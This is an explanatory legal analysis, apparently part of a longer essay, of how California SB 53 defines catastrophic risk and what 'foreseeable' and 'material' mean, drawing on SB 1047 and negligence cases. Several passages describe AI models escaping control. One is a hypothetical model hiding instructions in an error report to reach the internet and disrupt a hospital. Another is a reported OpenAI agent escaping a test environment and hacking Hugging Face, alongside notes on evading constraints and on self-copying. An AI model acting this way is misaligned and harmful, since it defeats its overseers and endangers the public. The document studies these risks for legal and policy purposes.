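# The "foreseeable and material risk" qualifier in California SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk

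## What does SB 53 require, and where does the phrase appear in it?

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law about the most powerful general-purpose AI models and the disasters they might help to cause. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin called it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had carried a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. Developers design their own safety practices, but the largest developers must publish theirs and follow them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) credits the law with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

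The law's central term is "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to mass casualties, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in one of three specified ways. The Act does not explain how predictable a disaster must be to count as foreseeable, or how likely or grave the risk must be to count as material. Developers make the first judgment about their own models, so a company that considers a danger too remote or too slight might conclude that it has no catastrophic risk to assess or disclose. How far the law permits that conclusion depends first on the rest of the definition.

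### Coverage and duties

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A processor performing a million billion operations per second would need about 3,200 years to reach the threshold, so developers run many thousands of processors in parallel.

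A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Developers below that threshold have fewer duties, however large their models are.

The Act has four main parts. Large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework describing how they assess, manage and mitigate catastrophic risks. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, and large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Every frontier developer must also report four kinds of critical safety incident to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), normally within 15 days. Finally, if an employee responsible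 for handling such incidents reports a breach of the Act or a serious danger from a catastrophic risk, the developer may not retaliate.

Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a portal for the incident reports and for the confidential summaries that large frontier developers must send about catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million per violation of the disclosure and reporting rules.

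### Where the words appear

The phrase "foreseeable and material risk" occurs four times in the Act. It appears twice in section 22757.11(c) of the Business and Professions Code, once in the definition itself and once in the line that introduces its exclusions. It appears twice more in a near-copy of the definition in section 1107 of the Labor Code, which governs whistleblowers. The two versions differ in one important way, as the full enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows. The Labor Code uses "foundation model" where the Business and Professions Code uses "frontier model", so an employee of a frontier developer can be protected when reporting a danger from one of the company's smaller models, below the 10^26 threshold.

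The Legislature also used the two adjectives separately in its opening findings. It wrote of balancing the technology's benefits against "the potential for material risks", and of developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". The Act does not define either word, even in section 22757.11, which defines twelve other terms. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but the Act schedules no such review for the definition of catastrophic risk.

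"Foreseeable" modifies only "risk" or "risks" wherever it occurs. "Material" and "materially" turn up all over the Act, attached to quite different things:

- a contribution to harm, in the definition of catastrophic risk and in one of its exclusions
- an increase in catastrophic risk, in one kind of critical safety incident
- a modification to a model, in the rule for counting training operations
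- a modification to a frontier AI framework, which the developer must publish and justify within 30 days
- the falsity of a statement about catastrophic risk or about compliance with a framework

These uses give limited help with the definition, because working out what makes a false statement material does not settle what makes a risk material.

### The definition, clause by clause

The definition opens with the qualifier "foreseeable and material". A risk is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the developer's position would have anticipated that kind of harm. It is material if its likelihood, size or both make it important enough to count. Because "and" joins the two words, a risk must be both to meet the definition.

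The risk must also arise from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. Under the Act, deploying a model means making it available to a third party for purposes other than mainly developing or evaluating it. The other three activities don't require a release, so a model can pose a catastrophic risk under the definition while it is still in training, while only the company's own staff use it, or while its weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves) are stored on a server from which someone might steal them. Whether a particular duty applies at that stage is a separate question.

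The activity must then "materially contribute" to the harm. It need not be the main cause, but a trivial contribution would not be enough. If a terrorist uses a model's advice to build a weapon, the developer's deployment of the model may be a material contribution to the resulting deaths, even though the terrorist also caused them.

The harm itself must be large enough to meet one of two thresholds. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, or the property damaged or lost is worth more than $1 billion. Many summaries get the first figure wrong. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, gave it as "50 or more people" in *California's SB 53*, and the property figure as "at least $1 billion". The casualty error lowers the threshold by one person and will rarely matter. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the analysis legislators had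 before them at a hearing on 11 September 2025, contains a more consequential error. Its synopsis refers to "more than 50 deaths" and omits serious injuries, though the next page recites the definition correctly. Deaths and serious injuries count together, so an attack that killed 10 people and seriously injured 200 would meet the actual threshold, but the synopsis would exclude it.

Property includes intangible property, such as assets that exist only as rights or records, but Section 22757.16 excludes lost equity value. Suppose an autonomous cyberattack destroys $300 million of a company's equipment and data, and the company's shares lose $5 billion in value the next morning. Only the $300 million counts as property damage under the Act, so the event falls well short of the damage threshold.

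All of this harm must arise from "a single incident", so sixty serious injuries in sixty unrelated accidents would not qualify, nor would a billion dollars lost to many separate frauds. The Act does not define "incident", however. A months-long hacking campaign by one model against a hundred companies might count as one incident or a hundred, which could determine whether the losses reach the required sum.

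The incident must also involve a frontier model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help to someone making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision in a way that is a cyberattack or that, had a human done it, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft
- evading the control of its developer or user

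The requirement that the model act without meaningful human supervision applies only to the category of cyberattacks and crimes. A model's expert help with making a weapon counts even if a person directs every step of the work. Cyberattacks are less clear, because the Act does not specify whose supervision matters. If the attacker's own direction is enough, a cyberattack in which a hacker directs the model step by step falls outside that category, however much harm it causes.

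These categories leave out much of what worried the legislators. The Committee's analysis discussed deepfakes, political manipulation, job losses and the concentration of the AI industry in a few firms, but none of these is a catastrophic risk under the Act unless it falls into one of the three categories. A risk must also meet the casualty or damage threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary obscures this by listing the threshold and the three kinds of conduct as four alternatives. On that reading, any evasion of control by a model would be enough. Under the statute, a model that evades its developer's control and harms nobody matters to the definition only if there is a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster on the specified scale.

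The definition excludes three kinds of risk. The first is risk from information that a model outputs, if the same information is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. The second is risk from lawful activity of the federal government. The third is risk from harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The first exclusion has more effect than the third, which adds little because the definition already requires a material contribution. According to the Committee, the first two exclusions and the rule on equity value were among the late changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns.

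A danger must meet every clause of the definition to count as a catastrophic risk. Most of the clauses concern whose activity led to the event, what part the model played, how many people it hurt or how much it destroyed, and whether an exclusion applies. An analyst could settle all of these points for an imagined disaster without knowing how probable it was. Only the qualifier concerns how likely or predictable the event is. The word "will" in "will materially contribute" adds no further test of likelihood, because it is the ordinary way to describe a risk. An engineer who warns of a risk that a dam will fail does not mean that the failure is certain.

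### A biological weapon, filter by filter

Suppose a company has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and plans to sell access to it. In testing, its scientists find signs that the model might help a person with modest laboratory training make and release a dangerous virus. Selling access would be deployment, which is one of the activities the definition covers. The definition also covers storage and use, so keeping the model in-house would still satisfy this part of the definition.

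The model's conduct belongs in the weapons category if its help is "expert-level". A school-textbook summary would not qualify, but working out why a particular culture keeps dying, as an experienced virologist might, probably would. The attacker still has to find equipment, materials and a place to work, but the model's advice need only contribute materially to the outcome. It does not meet that requirement if the attacker would have succeeded just as easily without it.

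A transmissible disease could easily meet the severity requirement. An outbreak that left 51 people seriously ill would exceed the casualty figure even with no deaths or property damage. The infections might spread over several months, but they would most naturally count as a single incident because they would all arise from one release.

The exclusion for public information is harder to apply. The Committee described a classroom exercise at MIT in which students without specialised training spent an hour with various chatbots. They got around the safeguards and obtained the names of four potential pandemic pathogens, methods for synthesising them, and the names of DNA-synthesis companies that might not screen orders. A developer could argue that all of this information had already been published. But the exclusion requires a publicly accessible source in "substantially similar form", and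 facts spread across many journal articles are not very similar to a single plan with its errors corrected on request. The Act does not specify how much weight to give that assembly and correction. The exclusion for federal activity would apply only if the risk came from lawful government work, such as a federal biodefence programme. The exclusion for other software would apply if a separate program had designed the virus and the model had contributed nothing material.

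If the case meets all the other requirements, the remaining question is whether the risk was foreseeable and material. The company would have trouble arguing that this kind of danger was unforeseeable, since the Legislature named biological attacks in its findings and the company's own tests pointed to the problem. Whether the risk was material is less clear. The company's scientists might estimate the annual chance that the model contributes to such an attack at one in a hundred, one in ten thousand, or one in a million, but the Act sets no probability threshold for materiality.

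## Why does the law define a risk instead of a harm?

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which was vetoed, the probability estimate in that example would have mattered in deciding whether the developer had done enough to prevent the harm. The bill defined an outcome, which it called "critical harm". If a model helped someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon, that would have been a critical harm, however improbable it had seemed beforehand. SB 53 puts the test of likelihood into the definition, so a sufficiently unlikely attack is not a catastrophic risk.

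### The two designs

SB 1047 listed four kinds of critical harm. The first was the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that resulted in mass casualties. The second was mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The third was the same level of harm from a model that acted with limited human oversight and whose conduct would be a serious enough crime if a human did it. The fourth covered other grave harms of comparable severity.

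SB 1047 put its risk language in the duties it set for developers. Before training, a developer had to write a safety protocol that would satisfy its duty of reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed "an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm". Before release, it had to assess whether the model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling such a harm, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. SB 53 imposes no duty of care and does not ban the release of such models.

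| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (enacted in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Defined term | "Critical harm": listed harms "caused or materially enabled" by a model | "Catastrophic risk": a "foreseeable and material risk" that work on a model "will materially contribute" to listed harms |
| Test of likelihood | In the duties: "unreasonable risk" | In the definition: "foreseeable and material" |
| Casualties | "Mass casualties", with no number | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured |
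| Property damage | At least $500 million, for two of the four kinds of harm | More than $1 billion |
| Main obligation | Take reasonable care, and do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a framework, and disclose summaries of risk assessments |

Although SB 1047 used the term "critical harm", its main duties would have begun before any disaster, and even before a model existed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of an earlier draft, described the bill's targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". That draft would have required "reasonable assurance" of safety, which the final text softened to reasonable care. Developers would also have had 72 hours to report an event, such as the theft of a model's weights, that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm occurring",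 even if no one had been injured.

The penalties partly support the impression. The largest fine for a first violation, up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, applied only if the violation had caused death, injury or loss of property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Injunctions had no such condition, so the Attorney General could have asked a court to stop a violation before anyone was hurt.

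Both designs therefore require a judgment about risk in advance, and the developer makes it first. They differ in what happens if the developer decides that the risk is small. Under SB 1047, the developer would still have had a defined harm to test for, and the Attorney General could have argued that its decision was careless. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risk. Under SB 53, such a developer may conclude that nothing meets the definition of catastrophic risk, although the effect on each duty depends on that duty's wording.

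The adjectives also differ in that a risk can be material without being unreasonable. Materiality depends only on whether the risk is important enough to count, while reasonableness depends partly on the benefits of taking the risk and the precautions available. For example, a surgeon should tell a patient about a 1% chance of dying in a heart operation, but may still be right to operate. "Material" suits a law about disclosure because a developer may have good reasons to release a model and should still tell the public about its dangers.

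### How the phrase entered SB 53

The phrase was in SB 53 before the bill required developers to publish anything about their models. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) dates the first amendment to 27 February 2025, and AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025) preserves the amended text. That version covered only a public computing cluster and protection for whistleblowers. It defined "critical risk" as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a foundation model "will result in" death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.

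The term seems to have come from SB 1047's whistleblower section, which protected employees who reported that a model posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm. The February bill protected employees who reported that a developer's activities "pose a critical risk". Its drafters were evidently reusing the old text, because one clause still mentioned "the risk of critical harm from covered models", using terms from SB 1047 that the new bill did not define. A whistleblower law needs a name for the danger that employees may report, and "critical risk" shortened the older wording. This is an inference from the texts, but it would explain why the definition describes a risk. The drafters first used the term for warnings that employees might give about their companies, and only later for what companies must disclose about themselves.

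That change came on 8 July 2025, when Wiener expanded the bill to cover safety protocols, transparency reports and incident reports. The July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shows that the term was now "catastrophic risk" and that "will materially contribute to" had replaced "will result in". The Committee's amendments, which entered the bill on 17 July, cut the casualty figure from 100 people to 50. Both changes broadened the definition, but the adjectives "foreseeable" and "material" stayed the same.

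Two other amendments that month limited what a developer could avoid by judging its own risks to be small:

- The 8 July text required a developer to describe how it excluded models from its safety protocol because they "do not pose material catastrophic risks". The Committee changed this to cover only models that were incapable of posing such risks.
- The same text required a developer to explain its decision to deploy a model only "if the deployment would pose a catastrophic risk". The Committee removed that condition, so every deployment would have needed an explanation.

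Neither provision is in the enacted law. The phrase "material catastrophic risks" was redundant, because the definition of catastrophic risk already required the risk to be material. The drafters do not appear to have had a precise threshold in mind when they used "material".

The early September amendments narrowed the definition in other ways. The July text had counted harm from a single "incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and the final text kept only the incident. The amendments also added the exclusions and moved the list of dangerous capabilities into the definition. The term had first appeared for whistleblowers, and they now faced a further test. Employees reporting a danger needed reasonable cause to believe that it was "specific and substantial" and resulted from a catastrophic risk, according to the September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

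The reasons for these late changes are unclear. Wiener could not recall the details when asked just after the bill passed, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. When the newspaper requested records that might show who had influenced the bill, the Senate Rules Committee supplied only letters from organisations and companies. The missing explanation matters less for the qualifier than for the exclusions, because "foreseeable and material" had been in the bill for six months by then.

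### What legislators said about the two words

The committee analyses explain other parts of the definition but give no reason for "foreseeable" or "material". In its July and September analyses, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection introduced the definition with a recommendation from the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which Newsom had convened after vetoing SB 1047. The group advised policymakers to focus on "marginal risk", meaning risk beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. The Committee's example was that a search engine might direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, while a frontier model could guide that person in making one.

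Marginal risk helps explain why the definition requires expert-level help with a weapon and excludes information that is already public. It does not explain the "foreseeable and material risk" qualifier, because how new a danger is doesn't determine how likely it is. The Senate Judiciary Committee considered the whistleblower version of the bill in April 2025 and repeated the definition without comment.

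The bill's supporters used "foreseeable" and "material" separately in statements to that committee. Wiener referred to "known and foreseeable risks" from advanced AI, which suggests that a risk could be foreseeable before anyone had confirmed it. The sponsors wanted to protect employees who report "material risks of serious catastrophic harm". They argued that a safety hazard in an older industry usually breaks an existing law, so the law already protects employees who report it, whereas dangerous behaviour at an AI company might be legal. This argument supports protecting reports of risk as well as lawbreaking, but it does not establish how large the risk must be.

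The Working Group's final report, the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, came out on 17 June 2025, too late to be the source of the phrase, which was already in the February text, but it may have encouraged legislators to keep the phrase. Wiener's press release said the report promoted guardrails that "reduce material risks while supporting continued innovation". The report also referred to "substantial risks" and described the evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as "unclear but growing", but none of these expressions comes with a threshold.

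The Act's findings also use "foreseeable" and "material," but they are only slightly more helpful. In the July version, the finding on material risks directly followed one that credited the Working Group with sound principles, and "material" there seems to mean serious enough to weigh against AI's benefits. The finding on foreseeable risks concerns the care that developers should take. SB 1047 would have made that care a legal duty, but SB 53 mentions it only in the findings, which no one can enforce.

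Some legislators may not have noticed that the definition concerned a risk. The Senate floor analysis, prepared for the final vote on 13 September 2025, described catastrophic risks as "events causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage", which defines a harm. A court would find very little in these documents about what the qualifier means.

### The case for a forward-looking term, and its cost

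The main argument for defining a risk is that disclosure is most useful before anyone is hurt. When the Legislature passed SB 53, no frontier model was known to have contributed to a disaster on the scale the Act describes, so a law that required disclosure only after such a disaster would have produced none. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned that acting early on limited evidence may prove unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared if AI's capabilities suddenly improve. The Assembly floor analysis quoted this warning.

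The Working Group drew a similar lesson from other industries. Tobacco companies concealed what they knew about smoking and lung cancer, and energy companies had internal simulations that predicted future harms. Like those companies, AI developers have important information that the public lacks, because they know most about what their models can do.

These are good reasons for requiring developers to assess and disclose risks, but not for putting "foreseeable and material" in the definition. The Legislature could have defined a catastrophic harm, as SB 1047 did, and required developers to report their estimate of its probability, however low. The best justification for the qualifier is that without some filter, a developer might have to examine every imaginable route to disaster. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association that opposed the bill, objected to planning for "every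 conceivable misuse scenario".

The Chamber did not think the definition solved the problem. In its letter, reproduced in the Assembly floor analysis, it called "catastrophic risk" vague and said that whistleblowers or regulators could interpret it subjectively. It feared that companies would be investigated over what a model might enable "rather than what it has demonstrably done". Part of this objection is mistaken, because the Chamber attributed the words "materially likely" to the definition, and the July text did not contain them. But the Chamber was right that the definition lacked an objective threshold. It expected the vagueness to hurt developers, but the vagueness could equally help them.

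A risk-based definition makes it difficult for outsiders to check a developer's judgment. After a disaster, hospitals can count the injured and insurers can add up the losses, even if people still argue about how much the model contributed. An estimate of a future disaster rests on test results and assumptions about attackers, and the developer holds most of that information. A wrong estimate can also take a long time to show. Suppose a company puts the annual chance of a catastrophe at one in a thousand when it is really one in a hundred. The chance of five years without a catastrophe would be 99.5% by the company's estimate and about 95% in reality, so five such years would give almost no evidence of the mistake.

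Independent review could provide an earlier check. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits from 2026, and SB 53 as amended in July would have required them from 2030. The September amendments removed the audit requirement and kept the qualifier.

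## When is a catastrophic risk foreseeable?

Without an outside audit, a lawsuit by the Attorney General is the most likely test of a developer's judgment. If the developer argued that it had nothing to disclose because nobody could have foreseen the danger, the court would have to decide what "foreseeable" means. California negligence law is the obvious guide, since judges have interpreted the term there for decades. But no court has yet applied negligence cases to SB 53, and the analogy is imperfect because those cases use foreseeability to help decide who must pay for an injury, while SB 53 uses it to help decide what a developer must assess and disclose.

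### Foreseeable does not mean probable

In November 1974, Charles Bigbee was standing in a telephone booth in Inglewood when a drunk driver's car left the road and came towards him. He tried to escape, but the door jammed and the car hit the booth. He sued the telephone company and others, partly for placing the booth 15 feet from a busy six-lane road. The trial court dismissed his case after the companies argued that nobody could have foreseen such an accident. The California Supreme Court reversed in *Bigbee v. Pacific Tel. & Tel. Co.* (1983), holding that a jury could reasonably find the accident foreseeable.

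The court explained that a harm can be foreseeable without being more likely than not. A danger is foreseeable if a reasonably thoughtful person would take it into account when deciding what to do, and even a slight possibility of injury may qualify. The exact way the harm happens does not have to be foreseeable, as long as its "general character" is. The driver's fault did not protect the companies, because reckless drivers were one of the dangers of putting a booth there. This part of the ruling matters for SB 53 because the person who uses a model to cause harm will often be a terrorist or hacker.

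The California Supreme Court's *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011) concerned a truck driver who parked beside a freeway to eat a snack. Adelelmo Cabral died when his pickup veered off the road and hit the truck. The jury assigned 10% of the fault to the truck driver and 90% to Cabral, but an appeals court overturned the verdict, mainly because it thought the collision was too remote to foresee. The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that a judge deciding whether a duty of care exists should consider a category of conduct, such as stopping beside a freeway. The jury considers the details of the particular stop when it decides whether the driver was careless.

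SB 53 creates no duty of care, so this division between judge and jury does not apply directly. A court would have to decide whether the definition requires a broad inquiry into frontier models or a closer look at the developer's own model.

The required degree of foreseeability can also vary. In *Kentucky Fried Chicken of Cal., Inc. v. Superior Court (Brown)*, the California Supreme Court said that when a business may have to protect its customers from crime, courts weigh the foreseeability of the crime against the burden of preventing it. The heavier the burden, the more foreseeable the crime may have to be. Assessing a risk and publishing a summary is usually less burdensome than withholding a model from sale, which favours a low bar for foreseeability under SB 53.

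### Whose foresight counts, and when?

The Act uses "foreseeable", not "foreseen", so a risk can qualify even if the developer's staff never thought of it. The Act also omits "reasonably", but this probably makes little difference, because the court in *Bigbee* used "foreseeable" and "reasonably foreseeable" for the same test.

Foreseeability is harder to judge when the evidence of a risk comes from a company's private tests. Suppose two companies train similar models. One tests its model and finds that it sometimes tries to copy itself to outside computers. The other never runs such a test. A court could ask what a typical developer would have anticipated, and the answer would be the same for both companies. It could instead ask what a reasonable developer with each company's information would have anticipated, and then the risk might be foreseeable to the company that ran the test but not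 to the other.

A developer arguing for the typical-developer standard could cite the California Supreme Court's August 2026 decision in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*. Patients who said an HIV drug had injured them sued its manufacturer, Gilead, for delaying a safer alternative. Gilead had compared the two drugs in a 14-day trial with 30 people. The court asked whether drug manufacturers "as a class" could know from such early trials that a new drug was safer, and concluded that they could not. It declined to consider Gilead's own internal deliberations at that stage of the analysis.

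Two differences would weaken an AI company's argument that its early safety tests, like Gilead's small trial, prove too little. First, drug companies work within a federal system that requires large trials before anyone may describe a new drug as safe, and AI has no equivalent system to settle when a developer knows enough. Second, the patients had to show that Gilead could have known the new drug was safer. Under SB 53, the issue is whether a developer should have anticipated a danger, and a worrying but inconclusive test can be a good reason to anticipate one.

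Courts consider a company's own knowledge when they examine a particular accident. In *Bigbee*, another car had hit a phone booth at the same spot 20 months earlier, and the California Supreme Court thought this made a finding of foreseeability especially reasonable. The most sensible standard for SB 53 would set what a reasonable developer would know as the minimum and add anything the company had actually learned. A company that found its model copying itself would face a foreseeable risk even if the rest of the industry had missed the problem. A company that never tested for self-copying could not use its ignorance as a defense if reasonable developers run that test.

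Foreseeability also depends on timing, because in *Gilead* the California Supreme Court judged it by the information available when the company acted, and warned that almost anything looks foreseeable afterwards. A truck driver parks at one moment, whereas a developer may train, store, use and sell a model over several years. A danger that nobody could have foreseen at release may become foreseeable a month later if another laboratory publishes a new test. Because the definition covers storage and use, a developer that keeps the model would then have a foreseeable risk to consider. The Act's timetable fits this reading, since large frontier developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and normally send Cal OES summaries of their internal-use assessments every three months.

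The right date for judging foreseeability is less clear for incident reports, because one kind of critical safety incident is harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". If a court used the date of the model's release, a disaster that was unforeseeable then would not qualify, even if the developer had learned of the danger before it happened. If the court took account of the disaster itself, every disaster would seem foreseeable. Judging by what was knowable just before the harm avoids both problems, although a disaster that was still unforeseeable at that point would not count as this kind of incident.

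### How specific must the anticipated event be?

Suppose a developer lists three ways its model might evade control: stealing a password, exploiting a flaw in the software that isolates it, and persuading an engineer to give it access. The model instead uses a fourth route that nobody had ever described. It hides instructions in a routine error report, and an automatic maintenance program carries them out, connecting the model to the internet. The model then disrupts a hospital network, and 60 patients die or suffer serious injuries.

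Whether a risk was foreseeable can depend on how broadly the court describes it. A court could describe the same incident as "a frontier model evades its developer's control and seriously harms many people" or as "a model uses an error report to command a maintenance program and disrupts a hospital". The risk was foreseeable under the first description, because the Legislature had named loss of control as a danger, but under the second it was not foreseeable and so was not a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it.

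The negligence cases favour describing the risk broadly. In *Cabral*, the California Supreme Court cited with approval an earlier ruling against defining a risk in an "ultra-specific manner". The defendant in that case had claimed that nobody could foresee a vehicle hitting a man who stood exactly four feet inside the line at the road's edge. The Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Kesner v. Superior Court* (2016), where workers had carried asbestos dust home and exposed their relatives. The employers only had to recognise that workers might bring the dust home; they did not need to know that one woman washed her partner's work clothes or that one man roughhoused with his nephew.

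SB 53's wording also supports a broad reading of "foreseeable", because the definition refers to a model "evading the control" of its developer or user without listing the ways this could happen. A narrow reading, which covered only the routes a developer had listed, would also favor developers that listed the fewest.

However, a description as broad as "AI may hurt people" would make every accident foreseeable. Courts have been more specific. In *Bigbee*, the danger was a car hitting someone in a phone booth beside a fast road, and in *Kesner*, the duty covered members of a worker's household but not strangers on the same bus. For SB 53, a reasonable description would include what the model does, the abilities or access that make it possible, and the scale of the harm.

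The developer's best argument in the hospital example could be that harm on that scale was not foreseeable. The risk of a disaster large enough to meet the definition must be foreseeable, so foreseeing a minor escape is not enough. A developer might expect its model to break out of a test and delete some files, yet have no reason to expect mass casualties. That argument would be weaker if the developer knew the model could break into hospital systems.

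### What could prove foresight?

Expert warnings can establish foreseeability even when experts disagree. The employers in *Kesner* argued that scientists in the 1970s had reached no consensus on the danger of asbestos carried home on clothes. The California Supreme Court replied that the employers had cited no authority requiring consensus. A medical journal had documented fatal cases in 1965, and federal rules issued in 1972 required separate lockers for work and street clothes.

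*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) similarly warns that without proper safeguards, powerful AI could cause severe and perhaps irreversible harm, though experts disagree about the probability. It also advises policymakers to consider simulations and adversarial testing as well as harms that have already occurred. After *Kesner*, a developer could not dismiss such warnings just because some experts doubt them.

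The Act's findings may be harder to dismiss. The California Legislature named "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control" as possible catastrophic risks, and cited the California Report as evidence that AI capabilities were advancing towards such dangers. Since the Act became law, no frontier developer can credibly claim to be unaware of them. But the findings are weaker evidence than the asbestos rules, which identified a substance and how workers might spread it. The Legislature wrote only that "there is concern" that advanced systems "could have" dangerous capabilities, without identifying a model that had them.

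The legislature also found that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk "in the future", which suggests that legislators were less worried about those models in 2025. The developer of an ageing model that still exceeds the 10^26 threshold could cite this finding in its defence.

A developer's own documents could also be used against it. In *Cabral*, a Ralphs manager had told drivers not to stop beside freeways because it was dangerous, and highway guidelines recommended keeping large obstacles at least 30 feet from traffic. The court mentioned both in finding the collision generally foreseeable. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer's framework to cover the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use. A company that has published a plan for this danger will struggle to call it unforeseeable. But a framework may describe only what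 the company would do if a future model became dangerous, so linking the danger to a current model would usually require test results or past incidents.

A near miss can supply that connection, as the earlier collision did in *Bigbee*. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and the attorneys general of 14 other states alleged in a letter that OpenAI was already "on notice of the risks". Citing news reports, they wrote that an earlier agent had left notes on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints, and that earlier tests had revealed disconnected monitoring systems. California's attorney general, who did not sign the letter, later sued OpenAI and called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

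No court has yet tested these accusations. If the reports are accurate, they are good evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen an escape, but much weaker evidence that it could have foreseen one causing mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage.

### The incentive not to look

If a company's own discoveries can make a risk foreseeable, a company that investigates less may have less to disclose. For example, a developer that never tests whether its model can help make a virus will have no alarming results for a court to consider. In *Gilead*, the California Supreme Court similarly feared that drug companies might stop studying alternative drugs if patients could later use promising early results to sue them. The court avoided the problem by refusing to impose the duty the patients wanted, but a court cannot do the same with a definition the Legislature has enacted.

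A common argument is that an objective standard removes a developer's incentive to avoid testing. Under such a standard, a danger is foreseeable if a reasonable developer would have found it by testing the model, even if the actual developer never looked. This argument works well for tests already common in the industry, because a company that skipped them would be judged as if it had run them.

A standard based on what a reasonable developer would find works less well for new kinds of test. A company that invents one may discover a risk that no reasonable competitor would have found, and the risk will then be foreseeable only for that company. The standard may also weaken if many developers stop testing at once, because a court would find it harder to establish what a reasonable developer does. Even when a company has clearly been careless, someone must still prove what the missing test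 would have shown.

The duty to follow a published framework reduces the largest companies' incentive to avoid testing for risks. A large frontier developer that skipped a test promised in its framework could break the law even if it had not foreseen any risk. The duty does not apply to frontier developers with lower revenue.

### Does the word exclude anything?

If a court described risks broadly and treated the findings as a warning to everyone, it would probably find nearly every danger in the definition's three categories foreseeable. The word "foreseeable" would then exclude almost nothing. Courts usually try to give each word in a statute some effect, so a developer could argue for a narrower reading.

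The word "foreseeable" can have a purpose without requiring anyone to predict exactly how a disaster would happen. Suppose a company removes dangerous biology from its training data, and the model fails every reasonable test of virology. A year later, a researcher finds that an unusual series of prompts makes it give expert-level help with a deadly virus. AI-assisted biological attacks were a well-known danger throughout, but nobody had reason to think that this model could assist one. We can reasonably call that risk unforeseeable until the researcher's discovery and foreseeable from then on. This reading fits the definition, which concerns the risk from a developer's work on "a frontier model", not from AI in general.

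The word "foreseeable" therefore excludes little, and it does not exclude dangers that a developer anticipated but thought very unlikely. Kroninger, who dissented in part in *Bigbee*, accepted that careless drivers are a foreseeable danger near any road, but would still have rejected the claim about the booth's location because the risks were "obvious but remote" and roadside telephones were useful. Under SB 53, a developer arguing that an obvious danger is too remote to count must rely on the word "material".

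## How likely must a catastrophe be for the risk to be material?

SB 53 does not specify how probable a catastrophe must be for the risk to be material, or over what period to measure that probability. The period matters because a steady 1% chance per year comes to about 5% over five years and passes 50% after 69 years. The word "material" also has at least four possible meanings, which imply very different thresholds.

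### Four readings of the word

Neither the words "will materially contribute" nor the civil standard of proof means that a catastrophe must be probable for its risk to be material. A developer could cite either one to argue for that reading, which is the strictest. But "will" is the ordinary way to describe a risk, even an unlikely one. The civil standard, under which courts decide disputed facts by what is more likely than not, concerns how sure a court must be of a fact, and a court can be quite sure that a 1% risk exists.

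This reading would also give the Act almost no effect. Few companies would release a model that they expected to help kill more than 50 people, so few would ever have a catastrophic risk to disclose. The Act requires large frontier developers to describe how they identify capabilities that "could pose" a catastrophic risk, and it makes some deception by a model reportable if the deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Both phrases suit a danger that varies by degree and usually has a probability well below 50%.

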